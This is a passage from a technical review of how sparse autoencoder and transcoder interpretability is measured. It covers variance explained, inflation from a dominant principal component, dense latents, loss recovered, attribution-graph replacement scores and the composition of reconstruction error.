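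Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, pointed out the discrepancy after it invalidated one of his own comparisons. He had calculated the ratio of averages for a clustering method and compared it with published autoencoder scores from SAEBench, a set of standard tests, which used the average of ratios. SAELens, a software library for autoencoders, also used the average of ratios. He considers the ratio of averages more sensible because it matches the ordinary statistical definition, while the average of ratios gives extra weight to tokens near the mean.

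In his tests, the two values were roughly proportional for different autoencoders on the same layer, but the ratio between them changed from layer to layer. Either definition can therefore rank autoencoders on one layer, but comparing scores across layers or publications requires knowing which definition each score uses. Every score below whose source gives a definition is a ratio of averages.

### Scores for large models and public releases

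Templeton and colleagues' three autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65% of the variance in the model's middle layer, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. The autoencoders had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, but the 65% minimum doesn't show how much the larger ones improved on the smallest. The share of dead latents, defined as those that never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens, rose from about 2% in the smallest autoencoder to 65% in the largest.

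Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how reconstruction improves with size. They trained TopK autoencoders on OpenAI's GPT-4, the largest with 16 million latents, and rescaled every activation vector to length one before calculating the error. For *n* latents, of which *k* are active on each token, their fitted formula for the unexplained fraction amounts to

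$$L(n,k) \approx 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

With 128 active latents, the formula gives an unexplained variance of 43% for 16,384 latents and 34% for 131,072. Adding latents shrinks only the first term, and the second keeps the error above about 18% however many latents the autoencoder has. This limit is uncertain, because a separate fit of error against training compute levels off at 9%. Gao and colleagues also found that larger language models need more latents to reach the same error at a fixed *k*.

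More recent releases provide autoencoders for many layers of publicly available models. Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago tested several of them on Wikipedia text for *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. These are some of their measurements:

| Release | Model and layer | Latents | Active per token | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 16 | 131,072 | 35 | 31.8% |
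| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma-3-1B, layer 7 | 65,536 | 57 | 5.0% |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma-3-1B, layer 13 | 65,536 | 60 | 11.3% |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma-3-1B, layer 22 | 65,536 | 62 | 17.1% |
| Qwen Scope (2026), outliers removed | Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 7 | 65,536 | 50 | 24.0% |
| Qwen Scope (2026), outliers removed | Qwen3-8B-Base, layer 18 | 65,536 | 50 | 32.9% |

The Qwen rows depend on which tokens are included. Qwen Scope removed extremely large activation vectors before training but didn't specify the cut-off, so Delisle and Tan tried cut-offs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length. Each removed about 0.8% of tokens at layers 7 and 18. Putting those tokens back raises the unexplained share at layer 7 from 24% to 102%, which is worse than guessing the mean, but lowers it at layer 18 from 33% to 23%.

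### When one direction holds most of the variance

These extreme tokens occur in transformers generally. Early layers write very large values, known as massive activations, into a few coordinates at a few token positions, often the first. These values are often nearly the same whatever the text, and they are linked to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of the model's attention regardless of their content.

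Variance depends on squared distance from the mean, so a few tokens with unusually large activation vectors can dominate it. In GPT-2, about 1.4% of tokens have such vectors. If these lay about 48 times as far from the mean as the other tokens, they would account for 97% of the variance.

Massive activations occupy the same few coordinates each time, so most of this variance lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the vectors are most spread out. In the middle layers of the ten language models Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

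Their argument splits the FVU into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. Let *w* be PC1's share of the variance. PC1 is perpendicular to all the remaining directions, so by Pythagoras the squared error on each token is the squared error along PC1 plus the squared error outside it. The variance splits in the same way. Dividing each part of the error by its own part of the variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

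An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error has a strong incentive to get PC1 right, since a small relative mistake there would cost more than a large one elsewhere. Delisle and Tan found that errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. Treating them as zero leaves

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1-w}$$

The unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 is therefore about 1/(1 − *w*) times the reported share. This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models where it was checked.

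In GPT-2, the autoencoder explains about 99.6% of the variance, and *w* is about 0.97. The formula gives 0.004/0.03, so about 13% of the variance outside PC1 is unexplained. The measured value is 14.1%. The difference comes from rounding, because even a small rounding error in *w* changes the result considerably when *w* is close to 1.

The last column of this table shows the result after a correction to the training method, described below:

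| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained overall | Unexplained outside PC1 | Unexplained outside PC1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 13.7% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.0% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 24.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% | 20.6% |
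| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 21.5% |

The Qwen autoencoder explains 99.96% of the variance overall, the most of any in the table, but it also leaves the most variance outside PC1 unexplained, at one third. The Gemma-2-9B autoencoder explains the least overall but ranks in the middle of the table outside PC1. The two autoencoders' unexplained fractions differ by a factor of 180 overall and 1.5 outside PC1.

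These autoencoders are small by the standards of public releases. Delisle and Tan gave each one four times as many latents as the layer has dimensions and allowed 64 to be active per token. In a separate GPT-2 experiment, doubling the number of latents lowered the unexplained share outside PC1 from 14.9% to 13.1%, and allowing 128 active latents lowered it to 11.3%. The percentages in the table could therefore improve, but the factor 1/(1 − *w*) is a property of the layer and applies to any autoencoder that reconstructs PC1 well.

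Sparse features still reconstruct much more of the variance than principal components do. In GPT-2, the next 64 principal components after PC1 left 54% of the remaining variance unexplained. Choosing the best 64 components separately for each token left 36%, while the autoencoder left 14%. The advantage was smaller in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the best 64 components left 47% unexplained and the autoencoder left 32%.

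### Does PC1 deserve to count?

PC1 is also part of the representation, so reconstructing it should arguably count in an autoencoder's favor. The language models depend on it. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the dataset average, GPT-2's loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73 and Qwen's from 2.58 to 8.44.

But PC1 carries little information about the text. When they instead gave each token the average PC1 value for its position, the losses of GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B almost returned to normal, with GPT-2's at 3.93. In these models, nearly all the useful information in PC1 depends only on the token's position. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.44, so its PC1 must also carry information beyond position.

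Delisle and Tan also trained linear classifiers on four text-labelling tasks, such as identifying a news story's topic or a review's sentiment. Average accuracy was 80.0% with GPT-2's full activation vectors and remained 80.0% with PC1 removed, even though PC1 accounts for about 97% of the variance. Accuracy with PC1 alone was 38.2%, barely better than guessing.

PC1 therefore matters for keeping the network working, but it is a poor measure of how much the latents represent about an input. Reporting PC1's share of the variance separately from the reconstruction score for the remaining variance avoids this problem and doesn't require training a new autoencoder.

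### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's correction, which they call PC1 bypass, changes the training as well as the score. They calculate PC1 from a sample of activation vectors, subtract each vector's component along it, and train the autoencoder on what remains. They add the original component back before passing a reconstruction to the language model, so the model still receives the signal it needs without the latents having to rebuild it.

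Delisle and Tan found that this cut the error outside PC1 by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in each of the other models. Much of the benefit probably comes from freeing latents that the autoencoder would otherwise use for PC1. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents in the ordinary autoencoder pointed at least slightly along PC1.

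The bypass stores one extra number per token, but this is not the main reason for the improvement. Reducing the autoencoder to 63 active latents, which kept the total at 64, preserved 99.4% of the improvement in Qwen and 68–80% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B.

Even with the bypass, between 11% and 28% of the variance outside PC1 remained unexplained. The overall score is still a poor guide to how much the features reconstruct, because it includes a component that the method copied. For example, the Qwen autoencoder with the bypass explains 99.98% of the total variance but 78% of the variance outside PC1.

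### Where the effect is small

The inflation is smallest where no single direction dominates the variance. Among the nine models, the two Gemma-2 models had the lowest factors, 4.5 for the 2B model and 3.3 for the 9B. These are still large enough to matter. In the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, the first principal component held only 11% of the variance, which gives a factor of about 1.1.

Leaving out the first token sharply reduces PC1's share of the variance in some models but not others. The share falls from about 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only to 92% in Pythia-1.4B, and it stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

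Many public releases avoid most of the inflation because of how their creators prepared the data. The median factor was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 autoencoders. OpenAI's researchers rescaled each activation vector, which stops a few long vectors from dominating. For the same GPT-2 autoencoder, the factor was 1.03 on the rescaled vectors and 10.9 on the original ones. Gao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's activations in the same way, so their scaling results are probably not much inflated either.

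If the true figure for Claude 3 Sonnet is near the reported minimum of 65%, a single direction can't have greatly inflated it. If one direction had held 97% of the variance and the autoencoder had reconstructed it, the score would have been at least 97%.

Gemma Scope 2 is a recent exception, with a median factor of 2.1. Its autoencoder for layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B leaves 11.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 24.8% of the variance outside PC1. At layer 7, the figures are 5.0% and 10.6%. Excluding PC1 therefore removes much of the apparent gap between Gemma Scope 2 and Llama Scope, particularly at layer 13.

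The same problem occurs in image models. In one layer of DINOv2-base, a network trained on unlabelled images, PC1 held 96.2% of the variance. An autoencoder left 1.3% of the total variance unexplained, but 34% of the variance outside PC1. In a version of the network with registers, which are extra tokens where it can store large values, PC1 held only 4% of the variance. Its autoencoder left 43% of the total variance and 44% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The overall scores alone would therefore suggest that registers make the network more than thirty times harder to reconstruct, although the unexplained share outside PC1 rose only from 34% to 44%.

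### Why reconstructed variance need not be interpretable

Even an accurate score outside PC1 doesn't measure how much of a layer people can understand, because every latent contributes to the reconstruction, whether or not it has a clear meaning. Gao and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign one to each region of activation space and reconstruct every vector perfectly with a single active latent. Those latents would reveal nothing about the structure of the representation.

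Heimersheim's clustering experiment comes close to this. He grouped activation vectors from two layers of Pythia-70M into about 4,000 or 16,000 clusters and replaced each vector with the centre of its cluster. When explained variance is defined consistently, this explained 72–87% of the variance, about as much as basic autoencoders but less than better ones, which often exceeded 90%. The first principal component may account for much of this result, since Delisle and Tan found that it held 82% of the variance in one of these layers, though on different text. A score in this range therefore doesn't show that the network builds its activations by adding up separate features.

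PC1 itself illustrates how latents can rebuild variance without having a clear meaning. Let **v** be the direction of PC1, **u** any direction perpendicular to it, and *a***v** the vector to reconstruct. A single latent pointing along **v** could do it. Two latents with the directions

$$\mathbf{d}_1 = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} + \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{d}_2 = \cos\theta\,\mathbf{v} - \sin\theta\,\mathbf{u}$$

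could do it equally well if each had an activation of *a*/(2 cos *θ*), because their components along **u** would cancel. At an angle of 80 degrees, each latent would point mostly along **u**, which has nothing to do with the vector it helps to rebuild. TopK limits how many latents are active but puts no price on large activations, so training has no reason to prefer the single clean latent.

Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 such latents in each model, about 1% of those in use, and different training runs produced different sets. They also tested whether written descriptions could predict when latents fire. One model wrote the descriptions, and another used them to rate tokens. The score is the probability that a token where the latent fires is rated above one where it doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. In GPT-2, the 100 latents with the largest effects on the output when ablated averaged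 0.47, compared with 0.75 for 100 random latents. When the describing and rating models swapped roles, the gap narrowed, with averages of 0.67 and 0.71.

With the bypass, the most influential GPT-2 latents scored 0.73 and 0.72, which supports the view that they had been hard to describe because they were rebuilding PC1. In Gemma-2-2B, where PC1 is less dominant, the most influential latents already scored about 0.80, and the bypass slightly lowered their scores.

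### Dense latents

Dense latents, which fire on more than 10% of all tokens, also often lack an obvious label. Researchers had suspected they were by-products of training, and some had tried to remove them with additional penalties. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of them reflect something real in the language model.

Dense latents make up a larger share of the latents active on a given token than of the dictionary. In a Gemma Scope autoencoder for the last layer of Gemma-2-2B, 21 dense latents of one type made up 20% of all dense latents, which implies about 105 dense latents out of 16,384, or 0.6%. Since each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, an average token activates at least ten of them. Delisle and Tan tested autoencoders of this size on other layers of the same model, and these had between 38 and 82 active latents per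 token. If the last layer is similar, dense latents account for at least an eighth of all firings there. The share would be lower in the middle layers, which have fewer dense latents than the last two.

To test whether training creates dense latents, Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by an autoencoder's dense latents from the language model's activations, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. The new autoencoder learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions spanned by an equal number of other latents, dense latents reappeared. If dense latents were only a product of training, they should have appeared in both cases, so this is good evidence that they reflect something in the activations.

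Many dense latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies above and below a middle value. Counting each pair as two features would overstate how many separate quantities the network represents.

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents in Gemma-2-2B into six types:

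| Type | What the latents track |
|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic or idea is active in a particular text |
| Nullspace | Signals that barely affect which token comes next; some regulate how spread out the model's predictions are |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token |
| Meaningful-word | Whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb |
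| Principal component | The direction of PC1 |

Position and alphabet latents have simple labels that might not be clear from the examples that activate them most strongly. For instance, an alphabet latent relates to the token the model is about to predict, but a list of examples shows the tokens already present.

The meaning of context-binding latents seems to change from text to text. One responded to facts about casinos in one passage and to healthcare in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened such latents while the model was writing, then asked another model which latent's examples the continuation most resembled. The judge found only 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53–80% when they came from other texts. These latents appear to have a role that a researcher can describe, but no single concept to name them by.

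Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, so their classification does not fully support their title.

They don't report how much variance dense latents reconstruct, but it could be considerable. A latent that is either off or active at strength *a*, and is on for a fraction *p* of tokens, contributes a variance of

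$$a^2\,p\,(1-p)$$

if its direction has length one and its activity is unrelated to that of other latents. A latent active on half of all tokens at strength 1 contributes 0.25. A latent active on one token in a thousand would need a strength of about 16 to match it. However, frequent firing isn't enough by itself. A latent that was always on at the same strength would contribute nothing, since variance measures only differences from the mean.

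In some layers, one pair of dense latents probably reconstructs a large share of the variance. Sun and colleagues consistently found an opposite pair in Gemma-2-2B that covers most of the first principal component (PC1). Delisle and Tan's scores for the Gemma Scope autoencoders at layer 12 of that model imply that PC1 holds about 20% of the layer's variance, even without the special token at the start of the text. A single pair could therefore reconstruct up to a fifth of the variance in that layer. Sun and colleagues found that the latents most aligned with PC1 were generally hard to interpret.

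### The variance carried by clean latents

The share of variance most relevant to strongly activating single features would count only strong activations of latents whose labels pass a test. Neither Delisle and Tan nor Sun and colleagues report this narrower share, and the scores for public releases count every latent at every level of activation.

The calculation itself is simple. Let *S* be the set of latents whose labels pass a chosen test of specificity, and let *τ*ᵢ be the cut-off for strong firing, such as half of latent *i*'s maximum. A reconstruction from strong, clean firings alone would be

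$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{clean}} = \mathbf{m}' + \sum_{i\in S,\; z_i>\tau_i} z_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

where **m**′ is a new constant chosen to make the average error zero, since the discarded firings also contributed to the average. The clean share is then

$$1-\frac{\sum_x |\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{clean}}|^2}{\sum_x |\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}|^2}$$

Anyone making this calculation should remove the first principal component (PC1) from all the vectors beforehand. Otherwise, the result would depend mainly on whether the latents that reconstruct PC1 happened to pass the labelling test.

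Contributions from different latents overlap, so the clean and remaining shares may not add up to the total. Suppose an autoencoder exactly reconstructs a layer whose variance is 100. The clean firings have a variance of 60 on their own, the others have a variance of 20, and the remaining 20 comes from the positive correlation between the two. Keeping only the clean firings leaves an error of 20, so they explain 80% of the variance. Deleting them from the full reconstruction adds an error of 60, which suggests a share of 60%. A careful study would report both figures.

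Adding up each latent's variance separately can be much less accurate when latents cancel each other out. Delisle and Tan measured the contributions of a group of latents unusually aligned with PC1 in directions other than PC1. The squared sizes of the individual contributions added up to 457 times the squared size of their combined contribution in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 1.9 times in Gemma-2-9B. Dividing variance among single latents is therefore nearly meaningless for this group in Qwen and inaccurate in Gemma.

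The choice of cut-off could matter less here than for counts of firings, because squaring gives strong activations more weight. In the invented unit from the first section, strong firings are 5% of the total but account for 93% of the squared activation. A real layer could give a lower figure if many weakly active latents contribute to the same token. The result would also depend on how strict the labelling test is, so plotting the share of variance against the required specificity would be more useful than reporting a single number.

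Gao and colleagues proposed a related measure that replaces the latents' real activations with activations predicted from their descriptions, then tests how well the language model performs. A latent with a poor description would contribute little to this score, however much variance it reconstructs.

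## How much of the model's behaviour the features preserve, and what they leave out

Variance explained weights every part of an activation vector equally, but later layers may depend heavily on some parts and not use others. Researchers therefore also test a reconstruction inside the model. They replace a layer's activation vectors with the autoencoder's output, run the remaining layers as usual, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. A reconstruction can score 98% on this test even when GPT-4, running with it, predicts text no better than a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

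### Loss recovered

The usual score compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by setting the layer's activations to zero. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, give the standard definition, which in simpler notation is

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1-\frac{L_{\text{reconstruction}}-L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{intact}}}$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

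In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0 when intact, 8.0 with a layer set to zero and 3.25 with that layer replaced by its reconstruction. The reconstruction adds 0.25 to the loss, compared with 5 for zeroing the layer, so it recovers 95% of the difference. The remaining 0.25 still raises perplexity by 28%. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, a model with a loss of 3.25 would have needed only (3/3.25)²⁰, or about a fifth, of the compute used to train a model with a loss of 3.0.

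The score also depends on the baseline. If the researchers replaced the layer's activations with their average instead of zero, and the loss rose only to 4.0, the same reconstruction would score 75%.

Gao and colleagues object to the zero baseline because their autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed so far. Setting it to zero raises the loss so much that even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. They prefer to measure how much pretraining compute a language model would need to reach the same loss as the model running on the reconstruction. Their 16-million-latent autoencoder recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on the zero baseline, but with it in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

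Both figures are correct, but the second hides most of what was lost. Calculating the compute figure requires a series of comparable models trained with different amounts of compute, which few outside researchers have. The figure also doesn't mean that the latents capture 10% of GPT-4's abilities, since the last small reductions in loss require by far the most compute. It covers the replacement of only one layer, five-sixths of the way through the model.

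Squared error and loss usually improve together. When Gao and colleagues enlarged their autoencoders while keeping the number of active latents fixed, the added loss followed a power law in the squared error. But reconstructions with the same squared error can preserve different amounts of the model's behaviour. Among GPT-2 autoencoders with 128 active latents, TopK damaged the model's predictions less than other designs did at the same squared error.

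Bricken and colleagues had already made the loss one of their three criteria for a useful set of latents, and they claimed only that the latents in their one-layer model explained "a non-trivial portion" of the layer. A score for that model wouldn't be comparable with GPT-4's, because its latents reconstruct the neurons of a feedforward block. Setting those neurons to zero is a much less destructive baseline, since information can still flow around the block.

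### Tracing an output through features

Loss recovered is a single number for a whole layer, so it doesn't show which latents produced a particular answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) introduced attribution graphs to show this. Each graph traces one output of a language model back through active latents to the words of the prompt.

The method relies on transcoders, which predict a feedforward block's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the predicted output of that layer's block and every later block. Researchers replace all the feedforward blocks with the transcoder and freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, at their values on the original prompt.

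The transcoder's predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add an error node at each layer and token to hold the difference between the block's real output and the prediction. With these errors added back, the replacement model behaves exactly like the original, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this is true only for the given input, because the errors differ for every prompt.

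Once the attention patterns are frozen, the direct effect of one node on another is linear, so a single number can describe each connection. The full graph is too large to read. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* restricts attribution to the 7,500 most influential latents, and for display keeps the top nodes accounting for 80% of the influence and the top connections accounting for 98%.

We can judge how much the latents explain by comparing the influence on the answer that passes through them with the influence that comes from error nodes. The exact match with the original model is no evidence that the latents explain anything, because a transcoder that always predicted zero would match just as well. The error nodes would then hold the entire output of every block.

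Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, set out the calculation that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. Let *A*ᵥᵤ be the direct effect of node *u* on node *v*. Dividing its absolute value by the total for all of *v*'s inputs gives *u*'s share of the influence on *v*:

$$\hat A_{vu} = \frac{|A_{vu}|}{\sum_{w}|A_{vw}|}$$

Adding up the powers of this matrix then gives the influence along paths of every length:

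$$B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \dots$$

Every path back from the answer ends at either a word of the prompt or an error node, and the shares ending at each add up to 1. The replacement score is the share that ends at the prompt. It is also the probability that a random walk back from the answer reaches the prompt before it reaches an error node. At each step, the walk moves to one of the current node's inputs, choosing each with a probability equal to its share.

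The completeness score is more local. It measures the share of each node's direct input that comes from anything other than an error node, averaged across nodes, with more weight given to nodes that have more influence on the answer.

Zhuo and colleagues trained four designs of cross-layer transcoder on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, and scored them on the same 100 prompts:

| Design | Active latents per token, all layers | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
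|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| TopK, equal number in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| TopK, budget shared across a training batch | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK, budget shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

In the best design, about 90% of a typical node's direct input comes from sources other than error nodes, but only 62% of the influence on the answer can be traced back to the prompt without passing through one. The second figure is lower because a path can have several steps, and any of them can lead to an error node. If each step had a 90% chance of avoiding one, a five-step path would avoid them all only 59% of the time.

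The JumpReLU transcoder explains the least variance but has the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger number of active latents, which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. A replacement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of active latents, and so is variance explained.

Zhuo and colleagues limited their 100 prompts to those where the model predicted the next token correctly but without near-certainty, and where that token was rare and hadn't appeared earlier in the prompt. These conditions exclude trivial predictions, but they also exclude every case where the model was wrong, and those cases may most need explaining.

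A replacement score of 0.62 does not mean that 62% of the model's behaviour has been explained. The score uses absolute values, so two opposing effects that cancel each other both count as influence. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can't show why the model moved information between particular tokens. The score also counts influence that passes through features nobody can interpret.

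Researchers also can't simply delete the error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes related graphs built from autoencoder latents. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the interpretable part of the graph depended on error nodes that people couldn't interpret.

Knowledge Atlas' *Circuit Tracing*, a secondary summary of Anthropic's work, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts. It adds that graphs are harder to read when a latent's role is to prevent an output. The percentage is only a rough guide, because it depends on the researchers' own judgement of "satisfying" and on which prompts they tried. It still suggests that tracing most of the influence through latents is far from enough to understand an answer. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other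 organisations have replicated and extended the method, and Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, hosts their work.

### Neurons on the same tests

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used the same tests to measure how well latents and neurons capture what a model does, and found that latents did not consistently do better. They studied models whose feedforward neurons can take positive or negative values, and counted the two signs of each neuron as separate units. They then kept only the most active units in a layer on each token, typically about 50, and set the rest to zero.

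When neurons were used as the features in Gemma 3 4B, the pruned layer at first approximated its original output less well than the dataset mean did, and it changed the model's predictions a great deal. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained a single matrix to correct the pruned output. With this correction, neurons changed the predictions less than transcoders did, but still left much more of the variance unexplained. The same pattern appeared in other models.

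Part of this advantage may come from the correction, because the researchers trained the matrix to preserve the model's predictions, whereas transcoders normally learn only to reproduce the block's output. Even so, one matrix can't restore information lost in pruning. The strongest neurons must therefore carry much of what later layers use, and some of the variance that transcoders reconstruct must matter little to the model's predictions.

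With between 10 and 100 active units per token, transcoders from the Gemma Scope releases scored better than neurons on replacement score, but TopK transcoders did not. Keeping every neuron would give a perfect score, so the comparison only shows how much influence a small number of units can carry.

Neurons and latents also overlapped. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a latent a "neuron feature" if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely match those of one neuron, with a cosine similarity above roughly 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up from 6% of the dictionary in the smallest model to 37% in the largest, but they accounted for 58% to 83% of all latent firings. They were rare in early layers. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders tested.

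Transcoders did improve on neurons for narrow concepts. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for a unit that responds to the phrase and checked whether the example that activated it most strongly contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of phrases when the unit was a transcoder latent and for almost none when it was a neuron.

In their interpretability test, neurons scored about as well as latents when only each unit's strongest activations were used, but noticeably worse when examples came from the whole activation range. This also matches the pattern found in single units. A neuron's strong activations can thus correspond to one concept and matter to the output even though the neuron as a whole is polysemantic.

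### What the reconstruction error contains

Error nodes and unexplained variance could consist of random noise, features that the dictionary lacks, or something that no list of directions can represent. Larger dictionaries would reduce only the error from missing features. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula in which some error remains however many latents an autoencoder has, and suggested unstructured noise as one possible explanation.

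Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, split the error in two. They looked for the matrix **M** that best predicts the error from the original activation vector, allowing for a constant:

$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}} \approx \mathbf{M}\mathbf{x}$$

The linear error is the part that **M** predicts, and the nonlinear error is the rest. Suppose a layer adds up 1,000 features along perpendicular directions and the dictionary lacks 100 of them. The error is then the sum of the missing 100, and a matrix that keeps their directions and discards the others predicts it perfectly. If a latent's threshold wrongly switches the latent off on some inputs, the resulting error appears only on those inputs, and no single matrix can reproduce it.

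Engels and colleagues tried to predict the errors of 329 autoencoders for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 models from the models' activations. A matrix applied to the activations predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. A weighted sum of the activations typically accounted for 70–95% of the variance in squared size. Larger autoencoders also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

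Reconstructions that are too short can't fully explain the linear part of the error. If an autoencoder made every reconstruction 10% too short, the error would be a tenth of the original activation vector, which is perfectly linear even though no feature is missing. The Gemma Scope reconstructions were about 10% too short. But if this were the whole explanation, the predicted error would point in the same direction as the activation vector, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the actual value was about 0.5.

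For layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and colleagues compared autoencoders with 16,000 to a million latents, of which about 60 were active per token. Their fitted curve for the unexplained share of variance with *W* latents is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317}$$

The nonlinear error stayed at about 12.2% of the variance throughout. The curve therefore implies this breakdown:

| Latents | Total unexplained | Part that shrinks with size | Linear part that remains | Nonlinear part |
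|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31.1% | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| 1,048,576 | 21.9% | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% |
| Unlimited | 18.6% | 0% | 6.4% | 12.2% |

Engels and colleagues attribute the shrinking part of the error to missing features, which a larger dictionary would recover. The last row is an extrapolation of the trends far beyond the sizes they tested. In some other layers, the nonlinear error did fall slightly in larger autoencoders.

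A better encoder might remove most of the remaining linear part of the error. Engels and colleagues kept each dictionary's directions but used a slower search to choose the activations. With a million latents, the unexplained total on the new fitted curve is 19.0%, down from 21.9%, and the curve levels off at 13.6% as latents are added. The nonlinear part hardly changed, at 11.7%. This suggests that some of the error comes from giving existing latents the wrong strengths, and that neither adding latents nor choosing their activations better removes most of the nonlinear part.

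The language model appears to use both parts of the reconstruction error, including the nonlinear part, because adding either one back to the reconstruction improved the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. Earlier work had found that reconstruction errors damage predictions more than random disturbances of the same size. This gap vanished when the errors were compared with differences between two real activation vectors instead, so they seem to be about as harmful as other realistic changes to a layer.

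It is harder to tell whether the nonlinear error contains missing features. To test this, Engels and colleagues trained one new autoencoder on the nonlinear error and another on the linear error. The first left 59% of the variance in its data unexplained, compared with 54% for the second, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test. Both differences are in the expected direction, but they are small.

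Missing features can also look nonlinear when they are in superposition. Suppose the missing features supply a fifth of the variance and the learned ones the rest, with both spread evenly over every direction in the layer. No matrix can then separate the two. The best linear prediction of the error is a fifth of the activation vector, which accounts for only 20% of the error's variance, even though the error consists entirely of missing features. So a nonlinear part of the error that stays constant up to a million latents could still include features too rare for any of those autoencoders to learn.

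### Concepts too rare to have a latent

There is direct evidence that dictionaries lack many specific concepts. Templeton and colleagues confirmed that Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them. But in their largest autoencoder, they found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

The researchers searched for a latent for each concept by giving the model a phrase naming the concept and taking the five most active latents on the last token. A language model described what each latent responded to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. This search could miss a latent that was active but not among the top five, or one with a poor description. The 60% figure is therefore evidence that coverage is incomplete, but not an exact measure of coverage.

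Coverage depended mainly on how common a concept was. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Templeton and colleagues compared whether a concept had a latent with how often its name appeared in the training text. A concept was more likely than not to have a latent once its frequency reached slightly less than one divided by the number of live latents. The largest autoencoder had about 12 million live latents, which puts the threshold near one token in 12 million. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents and proportionally more training text.

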